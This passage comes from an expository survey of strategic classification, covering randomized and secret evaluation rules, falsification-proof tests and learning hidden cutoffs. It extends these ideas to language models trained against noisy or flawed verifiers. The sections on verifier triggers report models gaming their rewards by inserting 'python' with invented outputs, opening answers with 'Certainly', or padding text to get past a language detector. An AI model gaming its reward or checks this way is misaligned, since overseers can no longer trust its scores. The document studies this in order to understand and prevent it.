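| Deterrence | \$1,300 | \$1,500 | \$2,600 | Games either rule and gets the loan | Does nothing and gets no loan |
| Settling | Nothing | \$1,200 | \$1,200 | Passes A honestly, games B | Does nothing and keeps a 50% chance |

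In the dilution case, passing both rules would cost more than the loan is worth, so the applicant games the cheaper rule and hopes the lender draws it. In the deterrence case, even the cheaper rule costs \$1,300 to game, more than the \$1,000 that a 50% chance at the loan is worth. Deterrence also covers applicants who could have afforded to game only one of the rules. The applicant who settles for one rule already has a 50% chance of getting the loan, and would have to pay \$1,200 for the remaining 50%, which is worth \$1,000.

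Qualified applicants who need to game respond in the same way. For each applicant whose behaviour changes, mixing removes errors if the applicant is unqualified and adds just as many if the applicant is qualified. For each mechanism, let $\beta$ be the share of all applicants who are unqualified and affected by it, minus the share who are qualified and affected. Geary and Gouk proved that

$$R(f) + R(f') - 2R(Q) = \beta_{\text{dilution}} + 2\beta_{\text{deterred from both}} + \beta_{\text{deterred from one}} + \beta_{\text{settling}}.$$

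Mixing rules therefore helps when the people it stops from gaming are mostly unqualified. Its harm to qualified applicants is limited to those whom at least one of the rules would reject on their honest features. The two rules should each be accurate on honest applicants but require different kinds of cheating to game.

Geary and Gouk illustrate this with two toy problems. In the first, a cluster of unqualified points lies between two clusters of qualified ones, and each classifier is a single dividing line. Unqualified points can satisfy either line but not both at once, so mixing the two dilutes their gains and cuts the error rate from 0.61 to 0.50. This shows how dilution works, but the mixture is no more accurate than rejecting everyone, since half the points are qualified. The second problem is more persuasive. A disc of qualified points lies inside a ring of unqualified ones, and the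 classifiers are parabolas at different angles. Mixing two of them deters many unqualified points and cuts the error rate from 0.43 to 0.34.

Geary and Gouk then tested mixtures of decision trees, which classify by a series of yes/no questions, on data about card fraud, borrowers in financial distress, and house prices. For each dataset they built a pool of nearly optimal trees, sampled 2,000 candidate pairs, and compared the best pair with the best single tree. The pair was more accurate by up to 0.13 on card fraud, 0.08 on borrowers and 0.15 on house prices. These gains were measured on one split of the data, with the difficulty of gaming set at the level that most favoured mixing. They computed how each applicant would respond if it knew the rules and maximised its expected gain, rather than observing real applicants. People who dislike risk should be harder to tempt with a 50% chance,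 so the model may understate deterrence for them.

The advantage appears only when gaming is moderately hard. If it is too hard, nobody does it, and the pair and the single tree are as accurate as they would be on honest applicants. If it is easy enough, everyone can satisfy both trees at once, and accuracy falls to chance. In between, under the experiment's cost formula, an agent is willing to move only about 71% as far for a 50% chance of passing as for a sure pass.

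At one cost level on the borrower data, the pair did worse than the single tree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the best possible distribution, because the search covered only equal mixtures of two different trees and used training data to choose among them. Larger mixtures brought a modest further gain on card fraud but no consistent gain on the other two datasets.

An evaluator can also create uncertainty without randomising. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the evaluator uses one fixed classifier and reveals only a set that contains it. Cautious agents game only if they can pass every classifier in the set, so enlarging the set can only reduce their gains from gaming. Hiding a fixed rule can work better than randomising openly at first, but Geary and Gouk found that this advantage disappeared once agents pooled their observations.

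### Treating like applicants alike

A lottery can give two identical applicants different results, and a qualified person may lose a place that a fixed rule would have given them. Geary and Gouk accept that this is a valid fairness concern. They reply that an evaluator who expects gaming and uses a fixed rule has to choose between one that cheats can exploit and a stricter one that turns away some qualified people, often those least able to game. Randomising reduces the pressure to game, which helps people who lack the means to do it. It also lets the evaluator publish the whole procedure. But applicants have to trust that the evaluator really draws at random, and Geary and Gouk suggest this may require audits or publicly verifiable randomness.

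Fairness can even count in favour of randomness, if it means treating similar applicants similarly. With a fixed cutoff, someone just close enough to reach it can pay and get in, while someone a hair's breadth lower has no chance. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, formalise this by requiring that the difference between two people's chances be at most a constant times the distance between their features:

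$$|P(\text{accept } x_1) - P(\text{accept } x_2)| \le M \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert.$$

They prove that, under mild conditions, no useful fixed cutoff can meet this requirement, whatever the constant. A random cutoff can, if its distribution is spread out enough. This also limits how much the burden of gaming can differ between similar people. But identical applicants can still be treated differently if they draw different cutoffs, so the choice between a random and a fixed cutoff depends partly on which kind of unfairness matters more.

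### Applicants who falsify the evidence

The examples so far start from a particular kind of rule or a particular set of applicants. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) instead look for the best possible test when an agent can secretly alter the test's inputs, as carmakers did with software that lowered emissions only during testing.

In their model, each agent has a state $s$, which measures what approving that agent is worth to the decision maker. Agents with $s \ge 0$ comply with the rules and deserve approval, and those below zero don't. An agent in state $s$ can make itself look like state $t$, but this lowers its payoff by $\gamma c(t \mid s)$, where $c$ grows with the distance between the two states and $\gamma$ scales the loss. Approval is worth 1 to every agent. The designer publishes the test before agents choose which state to present.

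The best test has a standard $\hat s$ stricter than the true requirement of zero. An agent who appears to be at or above the standard passes with probability $p$. One who appears to be in a lower state $s$ passes with probability

$$\max\{p - \gamma c(\hat s \mid s),\ 0\}.$$

This is the agent's net gain from falsifying up to the standard, so wherever the chance is above zero, the agent is indifferent between falsifying and telling the truth. The designer wants compliant agents below the standard to falsify and non-compliant ones to stay honest, and they do so in the equilibrium that Perez-Richet and Skreta select. Every compliant agent then passes with probability $p$, and non-compliant agents pass less often. The falsification is useful because it corrects for a standard that is deliberately too strict.

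The test has to pass some non-compliant agents by chance, for the same reason that Braverman and Garg's evaluator accepted 10% of an unqualified group. If it always failed them, those able to falsify enough to meet the standard would do so and pass as often as anyone. A small chance of passing without falsifying is enough to deter them.

How much the designer has to concede depends on the cost of falsifying. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's example, states are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and moving up a distance $d$ costs $\gamma d/(1+d)$. Their formulas give the following chances of approval.

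| Cost level $\gamma$ | Standard | Compliant agents | Just below zero | At −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 0 | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When falsification costs are high (1.5 or more in this model), the test needs no randomness. The designer raises the standard just enough that non-compliant agents can't profitably reach it, as with the cutoff at 52, and every decision is correct. Honest agents bear the burden of this accuracy, and Perez-Richet and Skreta find that falsification costs can take more than half of what agents would have gained under a perfect test.

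At intermediate costs, from 1.25 to 1.5 in this example, some non-compliant agents can meet even the highest possible standard. The designer still passes every compliant agent, but must also give the non-compliant agents closest to compliance some chance of passing.

Below 1.25, the designer also has to fail some compliant agents at random. A higher $p$ would give agents in very low states a reason to falsify. It would also help agents who already have some chance of passing, but in this regime the good and bad agents among them cancel out on average, so the designer gains nothing by approving more of them. The designer therefore lowers $p$ until the worst agents have no reason to falsify.

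If falsification is free and undetectable, no test can tell agents apart. Any agent can imitate whichever state has the best chance of passing, so all agents have the same chance and a pass carries no information. The decision maker can then only approve everyone if the average agent is above zero, or reject everyone if the average is below. In this example the average is −0.5, so nobody gets approval. Braverman and Garg's model has the same limit, because their randomised rule can rise only as steeply as gaming costs allow and has to be flat when gaming is free.

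A test can still be useful when falsification costs nothing, if the decision maker can detect it. Perez-Richet and Skreta show this in a version of their model with one good state and one bad state, where the decision maker can see how much the agent falsifies. The test has three grades. Good states get a high or middle grade and bad states get a middle or low one, in proportions that make the middle grade just worth approving on average. Any falsification puts more bad states into the middle grade, so the decision maker stops approving it, and the agent loses all the approvals it would have brought. With a finer scale of grades, the decision maker can get at least half the benefit of a perfect test, even if falsification costs nothing.

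### When a predictable procedure works better

Perez-Richet and Skreta's randomness requires an evaluator who is willing to accept some bad applicants. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, study an evaluator who refuses to accept any. In one of their examples, a biotech company is hiring a senior scientist, who needs some management experience and strong technical skills. The company reads each candidate's CV and then interviews them, and candidates can tailor what they present at each stage.

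A random order of tests makes this harder. A candidate who knows the order can prepare for one test at a time, but one who doesn't may have to satisfy both at once, which takes more effort. Yet Qiu and Shan prove that the best sequence of tests against this kind of manipulation has a fixed order. To keep out every unqualified candidate, the company has to set tests stricter than its real requirements, which also shuts out some qualified people. A fixed order makes it easier for qualified people to pass these overly strict tests. If candidates instead respond by becoming better qualified, the company can set tests that match its real requirements. It can then give both tests together or, under mild conditions, do equally well with a random order.

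Hiding which rule was drawn can also be a mistake when the evaluator is still learning which rule to use. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) model an evaluator who faces a stream of applicants chosen by an adversary and sees only their altered features. In one version, applicants respond to the published odds, as in Braverman and Garg's model. In another, the evaluator draws a rule and shows it to the applicant before the applicant responds.

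The evaluator does worse by hiding the draw from applicants. If the draw is hidden, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, much as it can for an evaluator who doesn't randomise. If applicants see the draw, the excess mistakes per applicant can shrink towards zero. Randomness still helps in that case because the adversary has to pick each applicant without knowing the draw.

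Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, improved the method with revealed draws so that its excess mistakes grow only with the square root of the number of applicants, the same rate as when nobody games. But they also proved that when some rule would make no mistakes and the stream of applicants is long enough, the known minimum for a deterministic evaluator's worst-case mistakes also applies to a randomising one.

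These guarantees cover the worst possible stream of applicants. Braverman and Garg, like Geary and Gouk, instead assume a stable population and an evaluator who knows how burdensome gaming is for applicants. Such an evaluator can set the odds so that gaming isn't worthwhile. One who is still learning can't be sure of doing this, and may do better to show each applicant the rule.

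## The case that the kind of error matters more than randomness

Mixed rules and random cutoffs deter agents who know the rule and weigh up what it would take to satisfy it. A language model has no such information when training starts. Training shifts it toward whatever scored well on average, so whether it ends up gaming the evaluator depends on how the evaluator's errors change those averages.

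### What random error does to an average

Suppose a grader passes wrong answers at the rate $\rho^+$ and fails correct ones at the rate $\rho^-$, and nothing else about an answer affects its chances. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. Gupta and Joshi put both cases into one formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

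Here $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. If the grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 30% of correct ones, wrong answers average 0.1, correct ones average 0.7, and $J$ is 0.6. When a model improves from 20% correct to 50% correct, its average reward rises from 0.22 to 0.40. With a perfect grader, it would rise from 0.20 to 0.50.

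The signal is weaker but still favors correct answers. Every wrong answer has the same 10% chance of passing, whatever its wording or format, so the model can raise its average score only by being right more often. That 10% chance was valuable to a producer who could resubmit a bad product and keep the best verdict, but a model trained on its average score can't exploit it.

A learner that maximizes its average score responds to each answer's chance of passing. With random error, all correct answers share one chance of passing and all wrong answers share another. Systematic error can give two equally wrong answers different chances, in which case the learner gains by switching to the one more likely to pass.

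When $J$ is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so the reward carries no information about which answers are correct. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers receive more on average, so training makes the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about the course of training. In their simplest model, each answer to a question is either right or wrong, and they work out the average effect of GRPO's updates. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, $\eta$ the step size and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

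$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether accuracy climbs toward 100% or falls toward zero. As long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where its accuracy ends up. The model must get the question right occasionally at the start, because if $p$ starts at 0, it stays there.

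Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their formula implies that the slowdown also grows as the model improves. With the 10% and 30% error rates above, training runs at about 61% of its noise-free speed when the model is right half the time, 38% when it is right 90% of the time, and 13% at 99%. A perfect grader fails only a good model's rare mistakes, but a noisy grader also fails some correct answers, which makes the mistakes hard to pick out.

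If training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, $J$ can also affect the final result. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that a lower $J$ makes the model less accurate at that point.

### Flipping verdicts at random

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

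| Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was slightly negative. Part of the collapse may have another cause, since a worsening model can write answers so long that the software cuts them off and scores them zero. The claim about fate remains open because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, with the noisy ones still behind the clean one.

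In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training seemed to tolerate much heavier noise. They flipped verdicts question by question, so every answer to an affected question got the opposite reward. With 40% of questions flipped, $J$ averages only 0.2, yet Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed. Verdicts on a flipped question push the model in exactly the wrong direction, so it must have improved because habits that helped on the other 60% carried over.

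Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flipping individual answers to do little more than slow training. Gupta and Joshi report results from Plesner and colleagues that conflict with this expectation. Flipping 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run.

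The tolerance also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B dropped to zero on MATH-500 with 30% of questions flipped, although $J$ was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning skills from pretraining, and another of their experiments suggests that Qwen relied heavily on such skills. When they rewarded 40 stock phrases such as "we know that" instead of checking answers, Qwen-2.5-7B still peaked at 70.21%, before it began to go over its reasoning repeatedly until it ran out of space. If a model can gain 65 points from a reward that ignores the answer, its gains under 40% flips are weak evidence of how well it learns from a noisy grader.

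Even purely random rewards can appear to improve a model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The cause is still in dispute, but memorisation is one possible explanation. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when this Qwen model trained on freshly generated arithmetic instead, it improved steadily with correct rewards, became unstable with random ones and collapsed quickly with inverted ones. This is roughly what the sign of $J$ predicts.

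### When the answer key repeats the model's mistakes

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the idea that this kind of training tolerates noise. They argue that random flips misrepresent the deterministic checkers that developers mostly use, so they left the checker unchanged and put the errors in the answer key.

Zhu and Kang started with an existing dataset whose makers thought its answer key contained only wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They removed the 16.4% of entries that were correct or couldn't be ruled out as correct, then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with a correct key, and no higher than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Across several benchmarks, the drop in score grew steadily from 1.5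 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong.

A wrong key always fails the correct answer and passes one particular mistake. Because the model had made these mistakes before, it repeated them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than with the correct key, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

The conflict with Lv and colleagues is therefore largely about what "noise" means. When 40% of questions have flipped verdicts, correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, whereas a correct answer never earns reward on a question where the key holds the model's own mistake. The conflict is also partly a matter of emphasis. Lv and colleagues' best score with 40% flips was 3.8 points below their clean run. With half the key wrong, the five algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried as remedies finished 3.1 to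 7.3 points below Zhu and Kang's own clean run. These losses look small next to a 67-point gain from a starting score of 5%, but large to someone deciding whether to pay for better data.

Zhu and Kang's results also show a limit of $J$, which ranks two of their cases in the wrong order. When every key was wrong, correct answers never passed and some wrong ones did, so $J$ was negative. Yet the trained model was slightly better than the untrained one when each had a single attempt (and worse when they had several). When the keys were random integers, almost nothing passed, so $J$ was close to zero, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. $J$ averages over all wrong answers, and here the outcome depended on which wrong answers passed.

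### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues set out to isolate that effect. They needed a task with a perfect verifier, so that they could add errors one at a time and still track true accuracy. They chose sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and generated new ones throughout, so the models could not memorise answers. They trained two models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each. This is the share of new sums each model then got right:

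| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
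| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

With random errors, accuracy lagged behind the clean run but mostly came close to it by the end. The exception was OLMo with half its correct answers marked wrong, which still finished 13.5 points short. Random false negatives hurt OLMo more than random false positives did, while Qwen was hurt more by the false positives. Rad and colleagues compared two noise settings at $J=0.3$ and concluded that false positives do more damage, but these results don't support that as a general rule for random errors.

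Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by padding its answers with repeated English words. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers within a margin of the true value, nearly every answer passed by about step 50. GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every answer passes, so accuracy stalled. The "Certainly" trigger produced a similar plateau. The models opened with the word and then did the arithmetic much as before. Some of the progress before the plateau may not have been better arithmetic. When Egashira and colleagues made the untrained Qwen model's sampling less random,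 it scored 53.3%, not far below the 64.3% it reached after training with this trigger.

With "python", accuracy collapsed. The models wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response ended in −33.0534. It passed anyway, and training reinforced this way of answering.

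Error rates measured at the start would not have predicted which verifier did lasting harm. The "python" verifier made very few mistakes at first, because the models rarely used the word, so its $J$ was close to 1. The verifier that rejected English began with a $J$ close to zero but did no lasting harm. Both verifiers' error rates changed as the models changed their behaviour.

The same three patterns appeared with a 32-billion-parameter model, with two other training algorithms and across repeated runs. But the task was always arithmetic, and the researchers planted the errors themselves.

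### Why some triggers do more harm than others

"Certainly" and "python" are equally deterministic and equally wrong as grounds for passing an answer. The difference lies in what else a model tends to do when it uses the word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call a trigger's conditional advantage. If $n$ of the model's answers contain the trigger, and they would earn the GRPO weights $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ under a perfect verifier, the conditional advantage is the average of those weights:

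$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n}{n}.$$

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and two are correct. The correct ones get a weight of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage for the group of four is the average weight of those three answers, (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A positive value means answers with the trigger are better than average.

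They then trained OLMo separately with 51 three-word triggers, each appearing in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of these triggers show the pattern.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | To use the phrase in otherwise normal solutions |
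| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | To solve the sums without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | To repeat the instructions instead of answering |

A trigger correlated with good work spreads along with it, even if the trigger starts out rare, and training stalls once everything passes. A trigger correlated with bad work destroys accuracy if it is common at the start but tends to die out if it is rare, even though the faulty verifier never fails an answer containing it. The rare trigger probably dies out because correct answers also pass, and if the model produces them more often to begin with, they receive most of the reinforcement and crowd the trigger out.

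The direction of a numerical error can also be a trigger, as words can. The verifier that accepted near misses allowed errors on both sides of the true value, and Egashira and colleagues also tested a version that accepted them on only one side. This version halves the range of wrong answers that pass, so the initial error rate is lower, but both models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

If the true answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that can't calculate exactly does best by aiming for the true answer. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105. The second verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, but it rewards the model for overestimating rather than just tolerating imprecision. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this kind of one-sided incentive explains the damage, though they did not test the explanation separately.

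### A trigger that works half the time

If unpredictability makes an evaluator harder to game, an unreliable trigger should be safer than a reliable one. Egashira and colleagues tested this in an appendix by having the verifier pass wrong answers that contained a trigger only some of the time. When the trigger "python" worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100.

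Gupta and Joshi say that the half-working trigger went unexploited because its conditional advantage was too low. That can't be the reason. Conditional advantage depends on a perfect verifier's verdicts, so making the faulty verifier less reliable doesn't change it for a given set of answers. What changes is the payoff. Let $\phi$ be the chance that the trigger rescues a wrong answer, $p$ the model's accuracy without the trigger, and $p_t$ its accuracy with it. Using the trigger raises the average reward if

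$$p_t + \phi(1-p_t) > p.$$

With "python", the model's answers are almost always wrong, so $p_t$ is near zero and the condition becomes $\phi > p$. A trigger that works half the time is no longer worth using once the model can get more than half the sums right honestly. The models started at around 20%, so "python" would have been worth using at first, but they presumably learned arithmetic before they had found the trigger often enough to learn it. On a task too hard for the model to get beyond 20%, it might well learn to use the same unreliable trigger.

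"Certainly" is different because accuracy is about the same with the word as without it. The condition therefore holds for any $\phi$ above zero, and unreliability alone doesn't remove the incentive to use the word. Even so, Egashira and colleagues found that training went better as this trigger became less reliable, which follows from the formula for random error. Once every answer begins with "Certainly", the verifier passes all correct answers and a random share $\phi$ of wrong ones, which is ordinary random error with $J = 1-\phi$. Learning stops if the trigger is fully reliable, because $J$ is then zero, but if it works half the time, $J$ is 0.5 and the model keeps getting better at arithmetic while still using the word.

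So the experiment doesn't show that unpredictability by itself protects an evaluator. A deterministic verifier that always gave half marks to wrong answers containing "python" would offer the same average reward, and a learner that maximizes its average score should have about as little incentive to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their result is what one would expect if a trigger is less tempting when its average reward is smaller, just as loan applicants were less tempted to game when they had a 50% chance of the money.

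Models can also fail to exploit perfectly deterministic errors. In another test, the verifier passed any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The models were mostly unable to hit the range deliberately, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the result was usually no worse than a delay. The damage was greater when the range lay near 300, about the length the models settled on anyway. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect.

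### Errors that are partly random

One objection is that real graders' errors are neither purely random nor purely systematic. The half-working trigger's errors, for example, depend on both a word in the answer and luck. Similarly, the verdicts of Ayyagari's AI judges changed from run to run, but mostly on certain items.

Graders with natural errors can do more harm than their error rates suggest. Lv and colleagues trained reward models to different levels of accuracy and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests. Training with a 75% accurate reward model worked nearly as well as training with an 85% accurate one. Training with a 65% accurate one worked much worse, and the resulting model lost to the best one by a net 25% of comparisons. In mathematics, Qwen had tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of questions. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and the weakest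 reward model's scores also clustered around the middle, so its errors may not be the only cause.

Human mistakes in answer keys can also make trained models less accurate. Zhu and Kang checked 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected items were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals.

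Some natural errors are systematic and still do little damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. The gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and over 800 steps the model did not learn to produce more of these wrong programs. Other graders in actual use have done much worse once a model found an input they always passed.

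It is also hard to predict which kind of error a grader will have. Grading the same answers twice shows which verdicts change, but not whether the model will learn to trigger the stable errors. Error rates measured on one model's answers also may not hold for a better model. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

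Even when errors are planted, their combined effect is hard to predict. Egashira and colleagues paired the "Certainly" trigger with the rule that failed answers in English, and gave the English rule precedence when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and was only delayed. OLMo, trained with the same pair of errors, collapsed completely.

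## Whether agents can learn a fixed rule that is kept secret

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, models learned from the verdicts, without being told, which words would get a wrong answer accepted. Keeping a fixed rule secret delays gaming, but the delay may be short because every verdict reveals something about the rule. This weakens a common defence of deterministic evaluators, that a fixed rule is safe as long as outsiders don't know it.

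### Finding a hidden cutoff

Suppose a program passes any essay with enough references, and the secret minimum is from 1 to 100. A student who can submit as many essays as they like tries 50 references first. If that fails, the minimum is above 50, so the next essay has 75. If the minimum is 68, the student might submit essays with 50, 75, 63, 69, 66, 68 and 67 references, and the seventh verdict leaves 68 as the only possibility. Seven verdicts are always enough, because each rules out about half of the remaining values and $2^7$ is more than 100.

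Noise slows this down, since some verdicts point the wrong way. If each verdict is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, finding one value among $n$ takes roughly

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

submissions. The denominator is the information in one verdict, measured in bits. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no reliable method can do much better on average, and *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives a method that comes close. For 100 values, the formula gives these figures:

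| Verdicts that are wrong | Information per verdict | Submissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 7 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | About 13 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | About 24 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | About 56 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | About 229 |

The rule becomes unlearnable only when 50% of verdicts are wrong, but then the verdicts are random and useless to the evaluator too. A student who needs just one pass also has little reason to work out a very noisy program's rule. If 30% of verdicts are wrong, an essay with too few references has a 92% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts, which is as many as the student would need to learn the rule without noise.

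Complicated rules can also be quick to learn. If the program requires some unknown subset of 20 features, about a million rules are possible, but a student whose essay has all 20 can find the rule in 20 submissions by removing one feature at a time. A rule that passed or failed each of the 100 reference counts arbitrarily would take 100 submissions, because no verdict would help predict another. Many real evaluators probably fall between these two cases. Agents soon learn the main pattern but have to find any scattered mistakes one by one.

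Limiting each student to one submission doesn't solve the problem if students talk to each other, since seven of them can run the same search. Students who compare results without planning what to submit learn more slowly. If their reference counts are random, they need 150 verdicts on average before they have seen both a pass at 68 and a fail at 67. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues mention a real case in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021). In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to reconstruct a secret credit-scoring formula.

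### What applicants learn together

Geary and Gouk simulated this kind of pooling with the datasets they had used to test mixtures of decision trees. Applicants knew six candidate trees but not which tree, or which mixture of two, the evaluator was using. They arrived one at a time, gamed the evaluator as well as their current beliefs allowed, and reported the verdicts they received to a shared pool. The simulation flipped 5% of these reports, and applicants used the pool to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In some versions the evaluator narrowed the list of candidates, and in others it revealed nothing more.

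On the card fraud data, a secret tree at first matched or beat a disclosed mixture. Within 100 reports, applicants had identified the tree, and its accuracy had fallen below the mixture's. The disclosed mixture kept its accuracy because applicants already knew everything about it except the next draw. Keeping the mixture secret helped at first, but the gain disappeared as applicants learned the odds.

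The secret tree had a much larger initial advantage on the borrower and house-price data, and applicants never became certain which tree it was. On house prices, with nothing disclosed, the probability they gave any one tree levelled off at about 30%. The secret tree's accuracy still fell to the level it would have had if applicants had known it, presumably because the trees they couldn't tell apart could be gamed in the same way. The final accuracy of the concealed mixtures was within 0.05 of the disclosed mixture's and higher than that of the best disclosed single tree.

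Secrecy lasted longer against the cautious applicants of *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, who game only if they can pass every rule that might apply. When Geary and Gouk gave such applicants two possible trees, the applicants could identify the right one by watching verdicts on the card fraud data, but not on the other two datasets. Cautious applicants avoid features on which the trees disagree, so their verdicts don't reveal which tree is in use. Geary and Gouk then had applicants deliberately present such features 5% of the time, even when this was against their interests, and the secret tree lost its advantage on all three datasets. Few individuals would sacrifice an application to learn the rule, but a company that coaches applicants might.

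These applicants had an unusually easy task, because they started with a list of six trees that included the right one, and the evaluator never changed its tree. Real applicants might need far more than 100 reports.

Changing the rule before applicants learn it brings a different problem, because the evaluator may also find it harder to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator who updates its rule after each applicant and hides the current version. Applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, much as students rely on universities' past cutoffs. When the rule is public, applicants who can't reach a pass don't change their features, so the evaluator sees the real features of those it rejects and can learn from its mistakes. When the rule is hidden, applicants have to guess and may change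 their features without gaining a pass, which makes the verdicts on them less informative.

When an evaluator doesn't randomise and faces the least favourable sequence of applicants, hiding the rule multiplies its mistakes by roughly the number of different kinds of applicant who can make themselves look the same. When applicants have long memories, the multiplier can instead be about $1/(1-\gamma)$, where applicants give each past rule $\gamma$ times the weight of the rule that followed it. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the evaluator makes about ten times as many mistakes.

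### When secrecy misleads qualified applicants

Secrecy can hurt the evaluator even if applicants learn the rule almost perfectly. In the earlier example with applicants numbered 1 to 100, a public cutoff of 52 made every decision correct, because the qualified applicants at 50 and 51 climbed to it. If that cutoff is secret and everyone thinks it is 51, the applicant at 50 climbs to 51, the one at 51 stays there, and the evaluator wrongly rejects both. If everyone thinks it is 53, the applicant at 51 passes but climbs one step more than necessary. The applicant at 50 gives up, because three steps would use up the full value of acceptance, and is wrongly rejected.

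Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. If the evaluator uses rule $f$ and applicants respond to their estimate $\hat f$, it is

$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f),$$

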